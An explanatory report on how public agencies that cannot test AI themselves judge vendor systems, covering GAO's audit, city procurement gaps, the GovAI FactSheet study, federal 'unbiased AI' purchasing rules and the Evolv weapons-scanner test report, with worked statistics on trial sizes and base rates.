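# How governments and militaries that cannot test AI themselves decide whether it is safe to use

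## Why buyers of AI often cannot test what they buy

Governments and armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to review medical scans, sort benefit claims, match faces and pick out possible targets in aerial images. Private companies supply much of this AI. An agency has to decide whether a system is good enough before using it, but many agencies cannot measure that themselves.

The problem arises even in minor purchases. The US General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings and negotiates contracts that other agencies can use, bought software to track the upkeep of its facilities and equipment. The software came with a customer-support chatbot that GSA had not requested but the vendor (the company that sells a system, whether or not it built the underlying model) had offered as an addition. Officials described the offer to the Government Accountability Office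 (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, for its report *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). Because GSA had set no requirement for the chatbot, it could not hold the vendor to a stated level of accuracy.

A wrong answer about a boiler does little damage, but police forces that buy face recognition and armies that buy targeting software face the same decision with far more at stake. They must decide whether to field the system, meaning to put it into real use by soldiers, police or officials rather than test it. Fielding is premature when the buyer does not yet have evidence that the system works acceptably in the conditions of use. That judgement depends on what the buyer knew at the time, not on whether harm follows.

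### What a buyer needs in order to test

Evaluation capacity means the staff, data, equipment, access and legal rights that a buyer needs to test a system and interpret the results. Suppose a benefits office wants to know how often a system misreads claims. It needs people who can decide what counts as a misreading and how many claims to check. It also needs a set of test claims that resemble the ones its clerks receive and whose right answers are known. The vendor must not have seen those claims, or it could tune the system to them. In guidance issued in April 2025, the White House budget office asked for test data that is as close as possible to the data of real use and that the vendor cannot access.

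The office also needs to run the actual system on suitable computers, since the vendor chooses the examples in a sales demonstration. Its contract has to permit the test, and should let the office repeat it and cancel if the results are bad. All this often takes weeks or months, during which the system is not yet helping anyone. If any of these things is missing, the others may be of little use. An expert without access to the system can only read the vendor's figures. Even with access, the office can only form an impression if it has no checked claims.

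### What the federal audit found

GAO's audit ran from October 2024 to April 2026. It interviewed officials from GSA and the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs. It studied 13 acquisitions in depth, from all of these agencies except Commerce, and analysed 44 contracts and agreements from September 2018 to February 2025. The 13 include an Air Force chatbot, face matching at airport security, software that detects seizures, and Maven, a Pentagon programme that searches imagery for possible targets. GAO chose them for variety, so they can't be used to estimate how often AI acquisitions succeed or fail across the government. It chose Homeland Security and Defense partly because their AI buying was relatively mature, and there is little reason to expect less experienced agencies to do better.

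The auditors sorted the officials' difficulties into six areas:

- access to experts
- protection of government data and intellectual property rights
- slow purchasing procedures
- requirements and contract terms
- early testing and continuous evaluation
- price and overall cost

All five agencies reported all six problems, partly because GAO started with the problems that most of the agencies had named and then checked them with the rest. The evidence is also officials' testimony about their own work, though officials seldom gain by telling auditors that they lack the skills to judge a purchase.

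The shortage of experts causes problems before any test begins. At Veterans Affairs, the team buying a system to help assess benefit claims had too little technical expertise and struggled to write useful criteria for choosing among bidders. Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency had trouble getting the data scientists and security specialists it needed to oversee a vendor after the contract was signed, and the work ran late. At the Pentagon, the office responsible since 2022 for overseeing responsible use of AI had filled three of its 10 authorised posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). The department counted 378 uses of AI that same month, according to a later audit, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. The individual services and defence agencies carry out most of the work, but the central office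 could offer them little help.

Hiring has not kept up on the civilian side either. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted more than 3,600 reported uses of AI in 2025, 69% more than the year before. From the start of 2025, the government advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise. In most entries, agencies did not say who had developed the system. Among the systems in use for which they did, contractors were involved in developing 72%.

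Officials at all five agencies told GAO that they had trouble choosing methods for testing AI, both before and after signing a contract. Staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement laboratory, explained that AI services vary so much that no well-defined universal test exists yet. A buyer therefore has to design a test for its own use, which requires the experts it lacks. Officials also stressed that buyers need to keep testing because performance can decline. GSA had begun to do this for USAi, its platform that gives agencies access to several companies' chatbots. GSA repeatedly runs the leading models through a set of tests, partly to find out whether new versions justify their often much higher prices.

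Rules that require testing do not give agencies the means to do it. Federal agencies must meet minimum safeguards, including testing before deployment, for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects on people. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact systems in use in 2025 lacked some of the required information about safeguards. Outsiders cannot tell from a blank entry whether anyone ran a test. Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to comply or stop using the systems, and FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports how they responded. Veterans Affairs filled in the entries for 90 deployed systems and withdrew four others from deployment. The Department of Energy relabelled two deployed uses, including Microsoft's Copilot assistants, as no longer high-impact. The new label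 may well be right for such office tools, but it also removed the duty to test them. Homeland Security and Justice had posted no update.

### How AI arrives without an evaluation

The natural time for an agency to test AI is during a competitive purchase, in which it publishes its needs, vendors send proposals, staff score them, and the winner negotiates a contract. But agencies acquire a good deal of AI without these steps. The most detailed account is *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2025). The researchers interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024 and compared their answers with the cities' handbooks and contract templates. All seven cities already used AI from vendors, and five could not build their own. The researchers conclude that most AI reaches cities outside formal competition. They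 found their interviewees through personal contacts, mainly in larger cities, and did not count purchases, so "most" is an impression, but the routes themselves are well documented.

Price thresholds create the largest gap in oversight. Below a certain sum, which differs from city to city, an employee can pay with a government purchasing card and skip competitive bidding. In some cities the technology department never learns of the purchase. One procurement director described the thresholds as a way to sort purchases by risk, using price as a proxy. This works tolerably for furniture but fails for AI, because even a free transcription tool can send residents' private information to a company that uses it to improve its models. One official feared this had happened after a colleague used such a tool. Staff can also lose track of what their city has bought. One employee told the researchers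 that the city had never bought anything related to AI, while colleagues in the same city said that it had.

Donated software can bypass the checks altogether. *Want Accountable AI in Government?* (Johnson, Silva and Heidari, 2025) describes how the New Orleans police used predictive policing software, donated by the data company Palantir, to help decide where to send officers. Because the software was free, the city council did not have to debate and approve the deal, and its members did not know about it. The public learned of it in 2018. National governments receive free offers too. *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, 2026) likens the current AI offers to the "free" upgrades that technology companies gave the Biden administration after a series of cyberattacks, and warns that such offers are not really free. A free trial could serve as a test if the agency decided beforehand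 what to measure, but otherwise it mostly gets staff used to the product.

Agencies also buy AI through existing contracts. A city can "piggyback" on another government's agreement, usually without renegotiating it. States do this on a large scale through a shared purchasing programme, which accounts for more than four in five of the state AI contracts in one dataset examined in *How State Governments Should Purchase AI* (Kim and Kesari, 2026). This saves each participant the cost of running a competition, but any clause missing from the original contract is also missing for everyone who joins it. The paper also classified 3,771 provisions in 215 AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah. It found that 77% were boilerplate, which makes up most of any contract, and 5.3% dealt with transparency, such as audit rights and reporting duties. Those transparency provisions number about 200,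 slightly fewer than one per contract. At the federal level, GAO reports that the disaster agency FEMA used an existing contract to meet a deadline and then could not require its vendor to test the system after the award.

AI features also appear in software the buyer already has, as with the GSA chatbot. Several city employees could not switch off new AI functions in programs their offices depended on. One city stopped paying for the video service Zoom because it was uneasy about the AI notetaker. GAO notes that agencies get improved tools sooner this way than through a purchase of their own. Veterans Affairs officials said that an ordinary federal contract can take two years to award, by which time the product originally tested may no longer be on sale. Agencies avoid that delay when AI is added to their existing software, but they accept a system for which they have set no terms.

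Formal purchases do not guarantee a test either. City technology reviews ask whether software is secure, easy to use and compatible with existing systems. They generally assume that the software does what its makers programmed it to do, which is not a safe assumption for a model that has learned from examples. In one chatbot purchase, the risk of false answers was "not part of the conversation" with the vendor. Cities often had to sign a contract before they could use the product. Some vendors refused to provide accuracy figures by demographic group, and others cited trade secrets to avoid filling in a standard fact sheet. When vendors did provide numbers, buyers could not always judge them. A privacy specialist who had asked a vendor for its R-squared, a measure of how closely a model's predictions follow the real outcomes, wondered, "How do we know if [what is reported] is good?"

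Some cities did better. One city's policy required an AI review, and its technology director rejected a vendor that called basic performance figures proprietary. Another city's gunshot-detection vendor supplied neither results nor advice on how to get them, so the city worked out its own measures. Elsewhere, reviewers could not stop a purchase, and Johnson and colleagues heard of many that went ahead although the vendor had not met the city's standards.

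### Why quality stays hidden

Most goods need far less testing than AI does. Buyers can inspect a desk before paying, and they learn within a month whether a printer jams. Economists use the term "credence goods" for products whose quality buyers cannot judge even after using them. Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term in 1973, and *The Economics of Credence Goods* gives repairs, medical treatment and software as examples. A motorist whose car runs well after a repair still does not know whether it needed the new part. AI is similar in many ways, according to *AI as a Credence Good* (2026), because users can see the price, interface and speed but see reliability and the cost of errors only imperfectly, even after use. GAO's cases fit that description. Army officials could reject targeting software offered at around $300,000 per vehicle per year without testing it, but they would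 have needed serious testing to learn how often it picked the wrong target.

Failures may be rare, and many leave no trace. If a system wrongly rejects one valid claim in 200, a clerk may not see an error for weeks, and will recognise it only if the claimant appeals. Accuracy also depends on where the system is used. FEMA staff found that a model for assessing storm damage had trouble telling types of dwelling apart, and they expected more errors in regions unlike those in its training images. A vendor can therefore report accuracy honestly and still give a figure that is wrong for a particular buyer. Agencies mostly buy AI as a service, and developers keep updating their models after the purchase, so last year's test may not apply to the current system. Even an unchanged model can lose accuracy as the cases it receives change, which is one form of what GAO calls "model drift".

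AI is closest to a credence good when nobody finds out the right answer, or when finding out takes about as much work as doing the task by hand. Other uses fit the label less well. A translator can check a machine translation, and Veterans Affairs dropped a suicide-prevention tool before full use because it added too little to what the department already had.

Hidden quality also affects what vendors offer. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) makes the classic argument, using the example of used cars. Buyers who cannot tell a sound car from a bad one (a "lemon") will pay only what an average car is worth. Owners of sound cars prefer not to sell at that price, so average quality falls and the price follows, until in the extreme case only lemons remain. Similarly, an AI company that spends heavily on making its product reliable may be unable to charge more for it, because customers cannot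 tell that it is more reliable.

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, tested this in an artificial market. Over 10 rounds of tasks, including spotting fake hotel reviews, participants could do the work themselves or delegate it to one of ten AI systems, some of them lemons. Each system had an accuracy score and a data quality score, which represented how well its performance would carry over to new cases. Participants who saw neither score used AI too little when lemons were few and too much when they were many, and they learned little from round to round. Showing participants only the accuracy score helped enough to offset a doubling in the number of lemons. Participants who saw both scores still gave only about 58% of their predictions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and lost around 20% compared with delegating everything. Participants did the tasks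 online, without the colleagues and lawyers that procurement staff can consult, but they had one advantage over most agencies because they learned how good a system was after using it. The experiment supports requiring vendors to disclose even partial figures. It is also consistent with the privacy specialist's complaint that figures are of limited use to someone who cannot interpret them.

### How much a clean trial proves

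A buyer that can run its own trials may see no failures, but the true failure rate may still be above zero. Under a statistical result called the rule of three, if n independent trials drawn from real use produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. After 300 trials without a failure, the buyer can rule out only failure rates above about 1%.

If a system fails in a share p of cases, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)^n. The bound is the value of p at which that chance is 1 in 20, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of (1 − p) is about −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. For 300 trials the bound is 1%, and 0.99^300 is about 0.049. Failure rates below the bound are still quite possible, since a system that fails once in 150 cases would get through 300 trials without a failure about one time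 in seven.

The formula holds only if the trials are independent and resemble the conditions in which the system will be used. Three hundred photographs from one camera on one bright afternoon are not 300 independent trials, and they reveal little about how the system performs in rain or darkness. The vendor must not have picked the cases, the system must stay the same after the test, and the checkers must notice every failure. If they catch only half, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles from 1% to 2%. Even if they catch every failure, a single one in 300 trials raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

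Even a valid 1% bound on the error rate may be too loose for a busy agency. An office that handles 10,000 claims a month could use a system that passed the 300-case trial and still make nearly 100 errors every month. To rule out error rates above one in 1,000, it would need 3,000 test cases without an error, and another 3,000 for each group of people it wanted to check separately. Detection of rare events is even harder to test. If one bag in 1,000 contains a weapon, testers would have to wait for about 300,000 bags to see 300 weapons, unless they planted some. The false positive rate, the share of harmless or non-matching cases that a system wrongly flags, is much easier to measure because harmless cases are plentiful. Small trials are also good at exposing bad systems, since 30 cases without a failure are enough to rule out failure rates above about 10%.

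Few agencies can check thousands of cases for every system and repeat the checks after each update, so they rely on other evidence to decide. They accept attestations, which are signed statements from vendors that their products meet a requirement. They also use third-party testing, done by a body that is neither vendor nor buyer, though either may pay for it. Some can use public laboratories or military test offices. Others rely on a system's combat record, another government's approval, or a small trial of their own.

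## Relying on the vendor's own statements: the GovAI FactSheet

The easiest evidence to get about an AI product comes from the company that sells it. An agency with no test data and no specialists can still ask a vendor how a system works and how often it is wrong. Hundreds of US state and local agencies do this with the same form, the AI FactSheet.

The form began in San José, California. In 2023 the city's staff asked companies how their products handled privacy and data, and the companies were hesitant to answer. Staff in other governments had run into the same reluctance. About 50 agencies held a first meeting that November. In March 2024 they went public as the GovAI Coalition, with a set of templates that included the FactSheet, according to the coalition's history on its page *Government AI Coalition*. A vendor can ignore one city more easily than several hundred agencies, and by August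 2025 the coalition had over 850 member agencies.

### What the form asks and who checks the answers

The GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems* has 23 open questions, which the vendor answers for the agency's staff to read. They cover the data used for training and testing, the system's current performance, the conditions in which it performs badly, and the errors and biases to expect. Vendors also have to explain whether customers can stay on an old version after an update, and whether the agency may read any study of the system's accuracy or bias. Full answers would give an agency much of the information it needs to plan its own test.

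Each question on the FactSheet comes with an empty text box, so the vendor decides what form the answer takes. One vendor can report an error rate and another the hours its customers save. A Carnegie Endowment article (2024), co-written by a San José employee, compared the contents to nutrition facts, though food labels, unlike FactSheets, must use units set by law.

The coalition keeps completed sheets in a searchable registry that serves as a marketplace, and vendors must submit a sheet to join. The coalition's reviewers mostly check that each sheet is complete, and leave agencies to judge whether the answers are accurate and technically sound.

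The FactSheet adapts two ideas published in 2019. One is the model card, a short document in which a developer describes what a model is for, how it was trained and how it scored in tests. The other is a factsheet that IBM researchers based on the supplier's declaration of conformity, in which a manufacturer itself states that its product meets a standard.

### What vendors wrote

*Disclosure or Marketing* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) is the first systematic study of completed sheets. The researchers collected 39 sheets that vendors had submitted by October 2025, including some that were not public. Two researchers separately scored each sheet on a scale published by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit, and then settled their disagreements. A score of 1 means little or no relevant information, 2 partial information and 3 substantive information. The team also interviewed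 nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies for 60 to 90 minutes each.

Vendors did best at explaining what their products are for. Sixteen of the 39 sheets earned the top score for describing intended use and its limits. For training data, 22 earned the lowest score and 10 the middle one. One vendor wrote that customer staff had trained the model, and another wrote that the company had used "tens of thousands of images", without saying what they showed. Answers about governance also lacked detail. Some vendors left the box for their responsible-AI strategy blank or pasted in a broken link.

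Performance results matter most to a buyer that cannot run its own tests, and they were the weakest part of the sheets. No sheet earned a 3. Twenty-one gave no performance results, although 18 of those mentioned a measure, such as accuracy, that the vendor could have reported. (The number of sheets with the lowest score for evaluation is 22 in a summary sentence of the paper but 21 in its detailed passage.) Where vendors did give figures, they usually described the test data only as "internal" or "proprietary".

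None of the reported evaluations used a public dataset, which would have let outside experts repeat the test and cities compare products on the same cases. A developer can tune a system to public test questions, but a test that nobody else can inspect gives a buyer even less evidence.

The vendors behind these scores had all chosen to deal with a coalition that promotes disclosure, so they may well be more open than the average seller. But a vendor might tell a serious customer in confidence what it would not put on a registry form. The researchers also had to decide which FactSheet questions matched which part of the scale, and they call the scores indicative. The finding that over half the sheets contain no results depends much less on such judgements.

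### What "90% accuracy" leaves out

One vendor reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". This is better than most of the answers, because it at least contains a number. Suppose the product is a chatbot that answers residents' questions about city services. Before the city could make use of the 90%, it would need to know:

- what counted as accurate, who judged the responses, and how they treated refusals and half-right answers
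- how many questions the vendor asked
- where the questions came from, and whether the developers had seen them while building the system
- which version the vendor tested, and when
- what the wrong answers were about
- how often the city's own staff get such questions right

The number of questions matters because chance affects the score more in a small test. If the chatbot answered 9 out of 10 questions correctly, the 95% confidence interval (the range of true accuracies reasonably compatible with that result) runs from about 56% to almost 100%. With 90 out of 100 it runs from 82% to 95%, and with 900 out of 1,000 from 88% to 92%.

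Even a large test misleads if its questions differ from the ones residents ask. Suppose the chatbot gets 98% of simple questions right, such as when the library opens, but only 58% of questions about who qualifies for a benefit. On a test with four simple questions for every benefit question, it would score 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 58% = 90%. If a city's residents ask both kinds equally often, the chatbot would get only 78% right and give more than twice as many wrong answers as the city expected. The score also counts a wrong opening time the same as a wrong answer that stops somebody from claiming money they are owed.

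The form has a question about test data and test conditions, which the phrase "internal testing" does not specify, but it has no question about the number of test cases or who marked them.

Another vendor, which sells an office chatbot, explained its figure better. It said it measured whether answers were both correct and relevant to the user's question, and reported a current score of 79.5% against a target of 90%. An official comparing the two sheets would probably still prefer the first product, even though the two vendors may have measured different things. Such comparisons could encourage vendors to report high scores with little explanation.

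### Why vendors disclose so little

Most of the vendors interviewed favoured stricter evaluation, partly because it would set their products apart. But a vendor that pays for proper tests may gain nothing by describing them on the FactSheet, because a competitor can write "high accuracy" in the same box without running any tests. Akerlof's market for lemons has the same problem, since buyers there can't tell good products from bad ones.

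Disclosure carries risks for vendors. Public records laws can expose what a vendor sends to an agency, and one vendor feared that its answers "could get right into your competitor's hands". The coalition's earlier template, the *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems*, warned vendors that it might publish what they wrote. Several vendors regarded their prompts and methods of adapting models as the main thing they had to sell. Small firms without lawyers were especially cautious about legal risk. These concerns better explain why vendors withhold their methods than why they withhold their results, since an error rate gives away few trade secrets, though a disappointed customer can quote a precise one back to the vendor.

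Some vendors don't know the answers. Many build their products on a model from a larger company, such as OpenAI, and cannot see its training data or how it works inside. One suggested a standard tick-box for the common models because "everyone is using GPT". But a vendor that cannot describe the underlying model's training data can still test its own finished product.

Many vendors also treated the sheet as an advertisement, understandably, since the coalition displays it in a marketplace. They promised to "revolutionize government operations", and one answered the question about performance by citing a 70 to 90 percent cut in report-writing time. Some buyers want this kind of answer. A city finance specialist said that agencies did not need the technical details, only to know how the product would solve their problem. Time saved is a fair thing to ask about, but it does not show whether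 the reports are accurate.

### The case for the FactSheet

Kuehnert and colleagues argue that agencies expect the wrong thing of the form, not that it has failed or that vendors act in bad faith. A public form that vendors fill in voluntarily can't settle whether a product is good enough, but it can start a conversation in which the vendor reveals more. One vendor wrote that poor results "totally depend on the use case", which is useless as a final answer but gives the city an obvious next question. A privacy specialist described a vendor that gave an imperfect but honest answer because it trusted the city not to use the sheet against it. In techbetter's *New research*, co-author Ravit Dotan advises agencies to judge a sheet by whether it contains enough information to start a useful discussion, and advises vendors to stop writing sheets like marketing brochures.

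The researchers volunteered in the coalition and worked with its leaders, so they were well placed to see such conversations. But their evidence that the conversations help is thin. It is mainly what participants told them, and they did not follow purchases to see whether the sheets led to better information or decisions. Also, the conversations require someone on the buyer's side who can tell a good reply from an evasive one, and both vendors and agencies acknowledged that agencies may lack such people. Even so, a non-specialist can notice that the performance box has no number in it and refuse to go further until the vendor adds one.

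The paper recommends that the coalition not base any quality certification solely on vendors' FactSheet answers. It suggests that agencies also use audits, trials or tests, and share their experiences with one another. Many agencies already look for outside certificates such as SOC 2, but these cover a company's general practices, like security, rather than whether its AI gives correct answers.

### Federal purchases and "unbiased" AI

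The federal government also relies on vendors' documents when it buys large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), that tells agencies to buy only models developed under two principles. "Truth-seeking" means a model answers factual questions truthfully and indicates when an answer is uncertain. "Ideological neutrality" means its answers do not favour a political doctrine, and its developers do not deliberately build in partisan judgements that users cannot see.

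The White House budget office turned the order into purchasing rules that December, in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). Agencies must request four things from a vendor:

- a policy on acceptable uses of the product
- a model, system or data card
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles, for which a general inbox is enough

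An agency may also request the results and methods of the vendor's own bias tests, or its scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. The memo does not require the agency to ask for these, nor does it require either side to run a test.

Agencies write the principles into the contract rather than requiring the vendor to sign a separate attestation. They should also make compliance a condition of payment, so that they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to fix a violation. In practice this is close to attestation, because a vendor that takes the contract promises that the model complies, and the agency's evidence is mostly paperwork from the vendor or the model's developer.

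Model cards can warn a buyer about known weaknesses, and they often report more tests than an agency could run. But a developer writes one card for all its customers. A vendor can point to good general benchmark scores without showing that the product improves the agency's work, as tairc argues in *A Minimum Viable Evidence Package for Public-Sector AI Procurement*. The card may also describe only part of what the agency buys. If a company builds a benefits assistant on another firm's model, the assistant's errors depend partly on the instructions and documents the company added.

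The government deliberately kept the requirement light. The order told the budget office to allow for technical limitations, avoid "over-prescription" and let vendors take different approaches. Vendors may satisfy the neutrality principle by disclosing, for example, their evaluations or the model's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a user types anything. The order also discourages demands for sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Vought added that agencies often buy through resellers and integrators, who know less about a model than its developer does. Weights are of little use to an agency with nobody to study them, and a demand that resellers cannot meet would reduce the choice of suppliers. These points are reasonable, but they do not explain why the memo makes even the vendor's own test results optional.

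The most detailed criticism comes from Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which has long campaigned for independent evaluation. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026), she objects that vendors evaluate themselves and that the government set no minimum level of detail for the cards. Her main example is Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which released Grok 4 without a card. The card it published later acknowledged political bias but gave no meaningful detail on what xAI had done about it, and the Grok 4.1 card did not contain the word "bias". Under the memo's minimum, an agency could accept such a card and still meet its duty to ask.

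Hickok also points out that agencies need to amend existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", and that most of the big developers already had contracts. xAI, for example, had signed an 18-month deal in September 2025 at $0.42 per agency. Complaints usually go to the vendor, which decides whether anything is wrong. Hickok contrasts this with the budget office's general AI purchasing memo of April 2025, which she reads as requiring independent evaluation.

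### Changes in 2026

Some agencies have since gone further than the memo's minimum. In May 2026 the Department of Energy, in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), told its purchasing staff to set minimum accuracy levels and required validation testing before a system goes into use, but did not specify who must do the testing. In the attached contract clause, the contractor "warrants" that it used reasonably designed processes to promote factual outputs. Because this promise covers only how the company worked, a system could make many errors without breaching it. The contractor also runs the bias tests, checks its own compliance every year and supplies a summary if the department asks. For now, the department has excluded the management contracts under which outside organisations run most of its national laboratories.

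GSA has been drafting a contract clause that could cover many more purchases. It published a first draft in March 2026 and, after industry protests, a much narrower one in June. *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), a comparison of the two by the law firm Crowell & Moring, shows that the June draft gave separate duties to the companies that develop, host and adapt a model and the one that delivers the finished service. This addresses a problem FactSheet vendors had described, since a company would no longer have to answer for parts of the system it cannot see. The June draft also protected trade secrets and exempted language models that are "incidental" to a purchase, which might well have included the unrequested chatbot in GSA's own building-maintenance software.

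The June draft would also have let the government test models against its own benchmarks, which could have reduced its reliance on vendors' self-evaluation. EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, and three other civil liberties groups opposed this because nobody had defined "objectivity" or "ideological neutrality" well enough to measure them. They said officials could therefore choose the benchmark that gave the answer they wanted and press developers to adjust their models to an administration's politics. The objection is much weaker for an ordinary requirement, such as how often a system misreads a claim, because clerks can establish the right answer. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that also had complaints about the draft, including its "unbiased AI" terms.

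GSA incorporated some public comments into the clause and issued it around the start of October, before formal rulemaking, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). The clause took effect on October 19 (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). The budget office's memo expires in December 2027 unless the office's director extends it.

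## When the seller pays the tester: Evolv's weapons scanners and the Gujarat audit experiment

An agency that doesn't trust a vendor's own figures can look for an outside test, and sometimes the vendor has already arranged one. Schools and venues considering weapons scanners from Evolv Technologies, a Massachusetts company, could read a favourable report from a university centre. Evolv had paid for the test and helped write its criteria, but the public report did not mention the payment. Emails and drafts later released through a public records request show in unusual detail how a vendor can influence an outside test.

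Evolv's scanner, Express, uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to sense the size, shape and composition of what people carry, and AI to tell weapons from phones and keys. Evolv advertised that visitors could walk through without emptying their pockets, which would mean shorter queues and fewer guards. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, said Evolv also claimed that Express would detect all weapons. By November 2024, over 800 schools in 40 states had the scanners, as did stadiums and hospitals.

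### The test in Columbus

The National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4), part of the University of Southern Mississippi, tests security products at real events and publishes reports to help venue managers decide what to buy. In October 2021 it tested Express at a stadium in Columbus, Ohio, and in March 2022 it published a score of 2.84 out of 3. Evolv told customers that this was validation by a "fully independent third party".

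The scoring does seem to have been independent. Three security professionals did it, one of them a retired Secret Service agent, and Evolv pointed out that it had not picked them. But NCS4 produced two reports, a 25-page public one and a 52-page private one. In 2022, BBC News' *Manchester Arena's weapon scanning tech questioned* described the private report, which gave Express 1.3 out of 3 for detecting large knives because the scanner had missed them in 42% of 24 walkthroughs. The private report also recommended "full transparency to potential customers", but the public one left out both the knife result and the recommendation.

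Averaging made the omission easy to miss. IPVM, a research firm that covers security equipment, found that the public report combined eight weapons tests into a single average of 2.7. A score of 1.3 hardly shows in that figure, because the other seven tests only have to average 2.9 to produce it. The overall score also included items that had little to do with finding weapons. Evolv earned full marks for a red icon that warns of a lost connection, and this counted as much as detecting knives. NCS4 did not test laptops or umbrellas, which were known to set off false alarms.

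Even the private results were imprecise. Express missed knives in 10 of 24 attempts, which is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 37% to 78%, and a different set of knives could have given a different figure. (IPVM puts the overall rate for knives at 53%, while the BBC's figure implies 58%.) But 24 attempts were enough to disprove the claim that Express detected all weapons.

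### How Evolv influenced the report

IPVM's *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results* gives the fullest account of the drafting, drawing on more than 1,000 pages of records. IPVM had long criticised Evolv, which had refused to let it test Express, but it published extracts from the records along with replies from Evolv and NCS4.

A draft agreement named Evolv as the "sponsor" of the test at a fixed price, which two people familiar with the costs put at about $20,000. Evolv also sponsored at least two NCS4 luncheons, listed at $10,000 each. NCS4 sent Evolv a template for the test criteria in July 2021, and Evolv returned the final version the day before the test. When an NCS4 director did comment on the criteria, the director suggested adding features that Evolv liked to show in its demonstrations.

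After NCS4 sent round a first draft in December, an Evolv executive wrote that the results "appear lower than expected". At least 14 drafts followed, and the public report shrank to less than half its original length. In one draft, an Evolv employee deleted the conclusion that the scanner did not consistently detect knives. In another, a warning that umbrellas and similar objects "will" cause false alerts was changed to say that they "may". The day before publication, Evolv's marketing chief asked whether NCS4 could delete a low score for the audible alarm. NCS4 refused, but it had already removed another rating that Evolv considered too low, explaining that the evaluators had not observed that feature properly.

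NCS4 said that it used tracked changes only to collect feedback, and that the evaluators approved every change to their comments. Although Evolv had advertised the report as a validation, NCS4 said that its exercises lack the controls needed for validation and that its reports are "not research output or a validation of capabilities".

Evolv argued that publishing the scanner's weaknesses would give attackers a blueprint. That is a fair reason not to list the knives that get through, but the BBC reported the 42% figure without naming them, and NCS4 could have done the same. Evolv also offered the complete report, under a non-disclosure agreement, to security professionals responsible for deploying Express, who could ask for it through a form called *NCS4 Full Report Request*. A school district could have learned about the knives this way before signing a contract. But the district would have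 had to know that the fuller results mattered, and Evolv decided who could see them.

Evolv also cited British testing. In 2022 it told the BBC that a government security centre had tested the scanner, but the Home Office would neither confirm nor deny this. In a February 2024 press release, Evolv said that Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) was among the testers that had found Express "highly effective". The BBC found that the NPSA does not do this kind of testing, according to Silicon UK's *AI Security Company Backtracks On UK Testing Claims*. Evolv changed the wording to say that an independent company had "tested and validated" the scanner against NPSA standards. That company, Metrix NDT, had run tests but told the BBC that it was "not correct" to say it had validated the system.

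A buyer can check such a claim by asking the named authority what it did. *UK security firm Thruvision's threat detection system tested by NPSA* (2025) is about a rival's scanner. Despite the headline, the NPSA seems to have checked the test rather than run it. Thruvision says the authority confirmed that the company had followed the right method and reported the results accurately, which is a narrower claim than government approval.

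### What happened in schools

In October 2022 a student in Utica, New York, was stabbed with a seven-inch knife that had passed through an Evolv scanner. School officials then raised the scanners' sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%, according to the FTC. The district later cancelled its contract.

Other districts bought the scanners after the BBC and IPVM had published the private results on knives. NBC Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv ‘made false claims,' ‘misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities* reports that Ohio's largest school district signed a $3 million contract about two months before a stabbing at a Columbus high school in April 2023. The district could have found the knife results by searching for them, though it may have had other reasons to buy, since the scanners did much better with guns. In Rockford, Illinois, a district spent more than $2.5 million on scanners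 for five high schools. The scanners found five knives and repeatedly raised alarms over laptops.

### Why "detects 90% of weapons" is not enough

Suppose that 10,000 people visit a stadium, five of them armed, and that a hypothetical scanner detects 90% of weapons and wrongly flags 5% of unarmed visitors. On average, it will raise 4.5 true alarms (0.9 × 5) and about 500 false ones (0.05 × 9,995), so fewer than one alarm in 100 will be for a weapon. Guards will have to search about 500 people, and after finding dozens of laptops they may well search less carefully. If the scanner's misses are independent of one another, the chance that at least one armed visitor gets past it is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%.

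The low share of true alarms comes mainly from the base rate, the share of visitors who are armed. If the base rate is b, the detection rate d and the false positive rate f, then the share of alarms that are right is

bd / (bd + (1 − b)f).

With 100 armed visitors instead of five, the same scanner would raise 90 true alarms and 495 false ones, so 15% of its alarms would be right. The buyer can't take this figure from a brochure, because it depends on what share of the buyer's own visitors are armed.

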